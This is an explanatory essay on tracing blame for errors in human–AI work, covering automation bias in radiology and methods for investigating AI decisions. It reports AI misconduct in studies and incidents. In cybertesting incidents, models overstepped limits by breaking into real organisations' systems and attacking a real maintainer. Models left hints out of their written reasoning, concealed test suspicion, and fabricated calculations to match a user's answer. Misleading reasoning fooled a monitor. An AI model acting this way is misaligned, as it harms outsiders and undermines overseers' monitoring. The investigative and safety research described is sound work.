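The answer also depends on who counts as comparable to the person who erred. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, trainees were randomly assigned a sensible or a misleading estimate. Trainees in their first three years chose the right management for 77.3% of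 cases with sensible estimates, but only 45.3% with misleading ones. The figures for more advanced trainees were 90.7% and 89.3%. So if a second-year trainee follows a wrong mark from the software and a panel of senior colleagues easily catches the error, the mistake may still be a common one at that stage of training, and the hospital may have been wrong to leave the trainee alone with the software. The trainees in the study read text instead of images, so the exact figures may not apply to scans.

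### How wrong advice changes decisions

*Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

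| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effects are very large, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, partly because the system was not a real product. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice and did not test what the radiologists would have done with no advice, so it does not directly support an argument that the patient would have been better off without the software.

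Taib and colleagues tested this. Their ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag. The median reader caught 71% of these unaided but only 39% with the AI.

This supplies the comparison missing from the invented table, a reading with no mark. If we treat the medians as averages, the AI raised the readers' miss rate on these cancers from 29% to 61%. By the earlier formula for the probability of necessity, at least about 52% of the misses made with the AI, (0.61 − 0.29)/0.61, would not have happened without it.

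That calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the two rounds, which is doubtful. When the AI had wrongly flagged healthy women's scans, the readers correctly cleared 39% of them in the second round, up from 21% in the first. They may have become more reluctant to call women back, in which case the absence of an AI flag explains only part of the drop. The study was a small pilot, intended mainly to help others design better studies.

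It still shows how much the substitution test depends on what the substitute sees. Most of these readers would have caught a typical cancer of this kind without the AI but missed it with the AI, so a radiologist who missed it looks careless if the panel reads without the AI and ordinary if the panel reads with it. An investigator should give the panel the AI's mark to find out whether the radiologist fell short of their colleagues, and needs a second panel without the mark to find out whether the software did any harm.

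Other recent studies have found smaller effects, or effects only in some groups. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

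The radiologist's AI training is weak evidence that the radiologist should have resisted the mark. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the AI. The harm to a doctor who read a bad suggestion was probably larger than the difference between the averages, because some doctors never looked at the suggestions and half of the cases contained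 no planted error.

People also often make the opposite mistake of ignoring an AI that is right. In a screening trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, an AI system read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reported that doctors recalled 14.2% of the women whom only a radiologist had flagged but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI warning may therefore also be doing what most colleagues would do.

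### Recording an answer before the advice appears

These experiments show how often wrong advice misleads people, but an investigator wants to know whether it misled this person. The most direct evidence is a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

Gor and colleagues collected such records in another part of their quiz tournaments. They recorded each team's agreed answer before the team saw answers from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations. The team could then keep its answer, adopt an AI answer, or give a new one. The advice raised the share of correct answers from 42.8% to 81.7%. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases, but this rose to over 10% when both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer.

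This design separates kinds of wrong final answers that an investigator would otherwise confuse. If the team was right at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answer, the advice very probably caused the error. If the team was wrong at first and rejected a correct AI answer, it could have corrected its error by taking the advice. If the team and the AI were both wrong from the start, the advice may still have done harm by discouraging the team from reconsidering. Teams that were wrong and had a correct AI answer available failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time overall, but 64.5% of the time when another AI teammate agreed with their wrong answer.

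The 1.7% is probably too low for other kinds of work, because these were expert players who discussed their answers as a group. People also often know whether they know a fact, and that kind of certainty is harder to have about a doubtful shadow on a scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a Milan study, led by radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they made their own reading first, they still changed a correct reading to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases.

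Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures. But every reader used the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Half of the cases were cancers, and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the easiest protection against being swayed. His own results only modestly support this advice, since reading first made little difference. But after an error, a saved first reading would show the investigator whether the AI's output had changed the radiologist's reading.

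### Measuring how much the person added

Douer and Meyer propose a number for how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automated system. It is the part of the person's behaviour that the system's output doesn't already determine. They calculate it with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a fair coin toss is 1 bit, and that of a certain outcome is 0. If X is the person's action and Y is the system's output, then:

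human responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X)

H(X) measures how uncertain the person's action is to an observer who knows nothing about the case, and H(X given Y) measures how uncertain it remains once the observer knows the system's output.

Suppose an AI marks half of all scans as suspicious and half as normal, and a radiologist disagrees equally often with both marks. The radiologist then also calls half of the scans suspicious, so H(X) is 1. If the radiologist agrees with the mark 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits:

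| How often the radiologist agrees with the mark | Remaining uncertainty, in bits | Human responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50% (no relation to the mark) | 1 | 100% |

Douer and Meyer also calculated the number for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the system is. In their example, once the system is more than twice as good as the person at distinguishing targets from everything else, human responsibility drops below 20%, even if the person makes every final decision. They conclude that merely keeping a human in the loop doesn't give that human a meaningful role. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two later laboratory experiments in which the predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and how responsible they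 felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task, who relied too little on a much better system and so contributed more than they should have.

This is useful for checking whether a supervisory job involves any actual supervision. If a reviewer approved 999 of an agent's last 1,000 requests, the vendor would struggle to convince anyone that the reviewer was a safeguard. But the measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much care went into any one of them. A radiologist who almost always agrees with the AI may still have studied the scan in question for ten minutes.

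A low score is also ambiguous. If a radiologist and an AI read the same scans separately and both get every one right, their answers always match, so the radiologist scores zero despite having read every scan. Another radiologist could score zero by clicking "agree" without looking, and a third because the scans are too poor for anyone to check the AI. Only the second did anything wrong, but investigators can establish that only by applying the tests of visibility, time and authority, so nobody should treat a low score as an excuse.

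### Judging after the outcome is known

The people who apply these tests usually know the outcome, which makes the human's mistake look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won, and asked how likely this had been given the rest of the passage, said about 57%. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

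*Outcome bias* is the related tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had suffered harm. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The proportion of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

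In the case of the missed cancer, a reviewer may therefore judge the same twelve-second reading more harshly if the patient died than if another doctor caught the tumour a month later. Hindsight also distorts the test of whether the tumour was visible, because a tumour is much easier to see when the reviewer already knows where it is.

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't seem to work. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those deciding beforehand said it should, but 57% of those judging the city after a flood found it negligent for not paying. Telling people to set hindsight aside made no significant difference. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, had more success when they asked neuropsychologists to write down a reason for each possible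 diagnosis, including those that had turned out to be wrong. An investigator could similarly ask reviewers to list reasons for calling the scan normal before they rate the radiologist.

Keeping the outcome from reviewers is a more direct remedy. Hofvind and colleagues (2005) compared several ways of reviewing old mammograms from Norwegian women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. Reviewers classified fewer of these cancers as missed when they read the mammograms blind, mixed in with others, than when they also had the later images that showed the tumour.

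A reviewer who receives a single scan from the hospital's lawyers can guess that there is something to find in it, so the hospital should mix the disputed scan with ordinary ones, include the AI's marks on them, and not say that any mark is wrong. This is the substitution test with a panel that knows no more than the radiologist did. Blinding is harder when an agent has deleted a database or a car has passed a bus, because reviewers have often already heard about the event.

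### What people can't report about themselves

An investigator will also ask the radiologist whether the mark influenced the reading. The radiologist may answer honestly and still be wrong. Pesapane describes automation bias as "invisible from the inside", unlike tiredness, which people can feel. Eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues suggest why. When the AI had failed to flag a cancer, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Over a half-minute reading, that is about one fewer pause, which nobody could notice in themselves. The change also seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection. The readers may mostly have looked at the same places but thought differently about what they saw, in which case they would have even less to report.

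When people work with a chatbot over many exchanges, its influence can be spread across dozens of small choices. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 records of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used language models to break each task into specific requirements and trace who had introduced or prompted each one. People set most of the goals, but in writing, data analysis and planning, the AI introduced between a third and nearly half of the detailed requirements. An engineer might ask for a script to delete old files and sincerely remember deciding everything in it, although the AI chose how old a file had to be before it was deleted.

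Kim and colleagues then had ten people plan a trip with an AI system, rate their own contribution and look at an analysis of the conversation. Nine said the analysis had helped them notice something they had missed. After seeing it, participants lowered their ratings of how much of the execution they had done themselves by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the scores shown on the screen may have influenced these ratings. The sample was also very small and included only frequent AI users planning trips. Still, an investigator should be wary of relying on an engineer's memory of who chose a setting when the conversation itself is available.

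Even a good record of influence isn't enough to establish whether the person did anything wrong. In another part of the study, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed the same records of coursework done with AI. They largely agreed about how each student had used AI, but one gave a student's work 0 while the other left its original mark of 100.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) calls this blurring of human and AI contributions "contribution dissolution". Ye argues that a trace can show where a judgment came from, but not whether anyone understood it and was prepared to defend it. An investigator can partly test this by asking the radiologist to explain the verdict before showing them the AI's output again. A good explanation is not conclusive, since people can construct one afterwards, but a radiologist whose only reason is the mark probably relied on it.

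People may also hide AI's influence deliberately. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might think they were lazy or careless. Someone in that position has a reason to use a private account, and a mistake will then look entirely human in the employer's logs.

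## Finding out why the AI did what it did

Investigators can put an AI system back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it makes the same mistake, which they can't do with a radiologist. They can also read the reasoning it wrote down, examine the numbers inside it and ask it questions. All of these methods can mislead, and they work best when the investigator starts with a specific question.

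In another invented case, a doctor asks an AI system to draft a prescription and types 50 mg for a drug that the patient should take at 5 mg. The patient's record also contains an old 50 mg prescription, which another doctor has since cancelled. The AI's draft gives the dose as 50 mg, the doctor signs it and the patient falls ill. The draft doesn't show whether the AI followed the doctor's wrong figure or misread the record and took the dose from the cancelled prescription, in which case it would have made the same mistake if the doctor had typed 5 mg. In either case, the draft also doesn't show whether the AI registered that 50 mg was dangerous and gave no warning.

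### Replaying the case with one input changed

The most direct test is to run the same version of the model many times on the recorded input, and then the same number of times with a single change. Suppose the AI gives the wrong dose in 18 of 20 runs on the original request, but in 3 of 20 after the investigator changes the doctor's figure from 50 to 5.

Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the draft depended heavily on the doctor's figure. There is also no confounding, because the investigator chose which figure the model received. The earlier limits for the probability of necessity therefore apply directly:

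- Lower limit: (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 ≈ 0.83
- Upper limit: 0.85 / 0.90 ≈ 0.94

If the replays reflect the true rates, the probability that the doctor's slip was a but-for cause of the wrong draft is between 0.83 and 0.94. But with only 20 runs of each version, the true rates could be 68% and 38%, the unfavourable ends of the usual 95% confidence intervals, and the lower limit would then drop to 0.44. With the same proportions in 200 runs of each version, the lower limit would stay above about 0.75, and 400 runs on a short request are usually cheap.

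The exceptions are worth reading too. The AI gave the wrong dose three times after being given a correct figure, so the 50 mg can come from somewhere other than the doctor. A third set of replays without the cancelled prescription would show whether the prescription was the source. In the two replays that didn't repeat the doctor's 50 mg, the AI may have asked for confirmation or changed the dose without saying so. Asking for confirmation would be evidence that this model can flag a possible error.

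Replays can't settle who should have caught the error, including whether the doctor should have reread the draft before signing. A program that copies the doctor's figure 90% of the time is working properly if the hospital bought it to type up prescriptions, but has a serious defect if the hospital bought it to check them. More replays can test some of the missing safeguards. For example, the investigator could add an instruction to compare every dose with the drug's normal range. If the wrong dose then appears in only 1 of 20 runs, the lack of that instruction was probably another but-for cause, attributable to whoever configured the system. The doctor's wording may matter as well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in an April 2026 summary that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. The AI might have objected if the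 doctor had asked whether 50 mg was right.

The investigator can also ask a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation, whether 50 mg is a safe dose of this drug. Together the two tests separate some of the explanations:

| Wrong dose after correcting the doctor's figure | Fresh copy objects to 50 mg | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No | The AI followed the doctor and probably lacked the knowledge to object |
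| Rarely | Yes | The AI followed the doctor although it had the knowledge to object |
| Often | Yes or no | The AI took the dose from somewhere else |

An AI can know enough to recognize a problem and still not notice it at the time. To find out whether it noticed, the investigator needs evidence about the original run.

### Feature-importance scores

The software that missed the cancer wrote no reasoning and can't answer questions. For such programs, developers often provide *feature-importance scores*, which rate how much each part of the input contributed to the output and can be shown as a heatmap over a scan. One popular family of methods calculates Shapley values for the parts of the input. Another method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. A heatmap with no weight on the tumour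 would suggest that the program overlooked it, while heavy weight on a text label in the corner would suggest that it misread something irrelevant.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, using some attribution methods' scores to infer how the output would respond to a change in a feature may be no better than random guessing. The result covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some baseline. *Linearity* means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

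For example, suppose a program's cancer rating depends only on the brightness of one region, and the rating is 0.2 for this scan and 0.7 for the baseline. Completeness then requires a score of −0.5 for brightness, whether making the region slightly brighter would raise or lower the rating.

The theorem concerns what the scores can guarantee, so they may still be informative about a particular program. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better once the question is specific. To learn whether the text label mattered, the hospital can cover it and run the image through the program again. This test can also mislead, because the program may respond oddly to a covered patch if its training images had none.

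### Reading the written reasoning

If the AI's reasoning trace for the prescription contains the sentence "50 mg seems high, but the doctor specified it", the investigator has good evidence that the AI noticed the problem and failed to report it. The investigator learns much less if the trace contains no such sentence.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models leave out what drove their answers in Anthropic's paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

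The professor's opinion is a lot like the doctor's figure. If the AI behaved like those models, it usually wouldn't mention relying on the doctor, so its silence is hardly evidence that it worked out the dose independently. The models in that study are old, but newer ones also leave things out. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, showed that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down.

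### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Even when the model wrote down a reason, that reason may have had little effect on what it did. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests this by cutting off the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and letting the model continue from there many times. Some continuations contain that sentence or an equivalent one, and others say something different. If the final answers differ between the two groups, the sentence affected the answer.

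Suppose the AI had written that "the doctor's instruction takes priority over the usual range". If the AI ends up with 50 mg in 95 of 100 continuations that contain this idea and in 90 of 100 that don't, the sentence explains very little, even if it sounds incriminating. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether models resorted to blackmail in simulated scenarios. An investigator who quoted those sentences as the motive would probably have been wrong.

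The method has trouble when the model repeats itself, because an idea the investigator has removed may reappear a few lines later. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling until the idea stops coming back. They also found that writing a replacement sentence by hand, which is quicker, had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. When a hint influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning, it did so through many slight changes in what the model wrote, so an investigator could examine every sentence and find none that mattered much.

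### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, it calculates many numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A *probe* is a small program trained to read particular information from them. To find out whether the AI registered the danger, a researcher could collect the activations for thousands of prescriptions labelled safe or dangerous, train a probe to distinguish them, and then apply it to the disputed request. Probes can be quite accurate in favourable conditions. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their test sets, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

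A probe that detects "dangerous dose" shows at most that the information was present. The model may not have used it, or the probe may have learned to detect large numbers instead. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by strengthening or removing the pattern that the probe found in the activations, then checking whether the model starts or stops warning about the dose. If the draft changes, the pattern can affect the output. But a strong edit can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so the change may reveal little about the original run.

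*Attribution graphs* attempt to trace the whole path from input to output. Researchers replace part of the model with an approximation built from features that people can often recognise, such as "Texas" or "a number near 36", and map which features influenced which others. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate reliably, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like an independent calculation, but according to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce it.

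An investigator would like to know whether the AI checked the prescribed dose or only made the doctor's figure look checked. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only part of what the model did. The method could easily fail to explain the case under investigation.

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. If the hospital uses a commercial system over the internet, only the vendor, an interested party, can apply them.

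### Asking the model

If an investigator asks the AI why it wrote 50 mg, its answer is new text generated from the same transcript the investigator can read. The model may have no reliable access to what produced the first answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. The attribution graph of its computation instead showed one path estimating the sum while another worked out the last digit.

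The wording of a question also strongly affects the AI's answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' computer systems during tests. Researchers stopped a recording of Claude Opus 4.7 at various points and asked it whether it was authorised to access the company's system. It answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note.

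After asking only the first question, an investigator could report that Opus 4.7 had misunderstood its instructions, or, after asking only the second, that it knew it was exceeding them. Investigators can still use the answers as leads to test with replays. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But replay seems better for deciding what caused an action, because it doesn't require the model to understand or admit its own reasons.

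### Separating a faulty set-up from the model's conduct

All four incidents occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. People had therefore made at least one clear mistake, and anyone who investigated no further could have recorded the incidents as human error.

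In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as nearer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that view and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' statements about their beliefs. Its researchers had shown each tool result from Mythos 5's incident separately to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but something about the situation had biased its interpretation.

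They then replayed parts of the recordings with deliberate changes:

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | It acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but still acted about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
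| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, but in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of replays, nearly always just reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped in every replay |

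The two models apparently went wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had assumed that it had permission, and clear limits from the testers would probably have stopped it. The humans' failure to set those limits is therefore a strong candidate for a but-for cause of that incident. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse because evidence that the target was real changed what it wrote but not what it did, so a misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. A clearer opening instruction might not have been enough, since a few turns of the model's own activity considerably weakened the effect of the reminder, and the run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

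In another incident, an internal research model lost its target because the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, it got into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name, but this restraint may have been lucky. When the researchers replayed the recording from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they gave it permission to give up if the environment had failed, it abandoned the task within four turns of losing the target in every replay. The set-up's lack of a way out may therefore have mattered as much as its internet connection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did have a command for abandoning its task, but the command didn't work, and the model tried it eight times.

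To judge whether the conduct was unusual, the researchers applied something like the substitution test to the AI. They placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and let them take one turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. So a different model in the same faulty set-up would often have stopped. The comparison is imperfect because the substitutes were continuing from a long record of another model's actions. In the research model's incident, however, Opus 5 almost never backed off.

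Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had privately recognised that its surroundings were real, using a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Of 234 actions where the model had called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions for 44 (19%) contained a signal that the surroundings were real. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence and has not established that the model was knowingly dishonest.

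In its conclusion, Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the models' conduct a second failure that the error exposed. The word "proximate" doesn't make the configuration error the larger cause. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. If better-behaved models would also have stopped, both faults were but-for causes, meaning that correcting either one would have been enough.

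Attributing the second failure to "the AI" also involves people, because it includes a product decision by the developer, Anthropic. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees had found that version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct, though it found no single root cause.

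### The replay where the facts made no difference

AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, but its internet connection was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to compromise a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. The Record reported that AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

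The model had described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this had caused the attack by editing a summary of the run's history. In long agent runs, the software replaces the history with a summary when it grows too long for the model to process, and the model continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real, and let the model continue in a safe simulation. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm anyone.

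After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The result largely rules out the account most sympathetic to the model, that it made an honest mistake because the testers hadn't made the facts clear. In these replays the model could state the facts correctly when asked, and it attacked anyway. But the explicit prohibition worked in 22 of 25 runs, so AISI's failure to say what was off limits could still have been a but-for cause. Both the permissive set-up and the model's conduct therefore remain on the list of causes.

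This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement about the live internet did stop Mythos 5. But the exercises were different, and Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI put its facts in a summary of earlier work. Position may explain much of the difference, since Anthropic found that reminders become less effective within a few turns. An investigator should therefore try a correction in more than one place before concluding that it would have made no difference.

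Järviniemi and colleagues found the same mismatch between answers and conduct in six of the seven models they tested this way, though in three of the six it largely disappeared when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. They also built 100 simulated exercises to compare models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The set-up was the same for every model, so it is unlikely to explain differences this large. However, the newer Claude models may have done well partly because they recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct, and the investigators could not tell how much this affected the results.

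AISI treats the two causes separately in its response. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. AISI could do all of this without first explaining why the model acted as it did.

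### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Written reasoning can mislead an investigator by what it includes as well as by what it leaves out. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the recording of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results. The model's repeated claims in its reasoning that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor. An investigator should perhaps read the actions before the reasoning.

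AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

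The trend changes little for the prescription error, because copying a dose or comparing it with a normal range takes a person seconds, and a model never needed to write anything down to do it. It matters more for long tasks, where investigators could once assume that a model had to do its difficult thinking in writing. AISI tested deliberate omission only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The written record of a long run is therefore still worth reading, but the absence of a thought from that record is becoming weaker evidence that the model didn't have it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists understanding what happened after an incident as one of the purposes of oversight, so the decline it describes directly affects investigators.

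Replay avoids this problem, but the model may realise it is in a replay. In 89% of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their reconstruction of the incident. The risk arises mainly with agents whose tool results someone has to invent. It is much lower in simple cases, such as resending the recorded prescription request, because the model receives exactly what it received the first time.

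### The human side stays closed

No comparable tool exists for the doctor. An investigator can't give the same doctor the same request 20 times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, to find out how often they would have signed a draft with a different dose. The nearest substitute is a panel of other doctors, but that measures what doctors generally do. The investigator also can't return the doctor's thinking to a particular moment and let it continue differently, or recover what the doctor noticed while reading the draft. The investigator can ask the doctor, but the doctor's account has some of the same weaknesses as the model's and can't be checked against a replay.

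After investigators have replayed the AI 400 times and interviewed the doctor once, the AI may look like the main cause partly because it was the only contributor that anyone could test.

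## Checking attributions against known and disputed answers

Researchers can test an investigator's method even though nobody can look up the true cause of a real error, such as a missed cancer. They can plant an error in a task that was going well and see whether the method finds it. The right answer is then known, but planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Researchers can also apply the method to real failures and compare its findings with experts' judgments, though experts often disagree.

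Researchers have done most of this testing on teams made up entirely of AI agents, in which one agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code. When the team fails, a *judge*, usually a language model, reads the trace of the run. It names the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

### Scores against experts' answers

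Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first test of this kind, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Who&When contains failed runs from 127 agent systems, in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

Judges have improved a lot since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on short traces, which average 9 steps, and long ones, which average 29:

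| Judge | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
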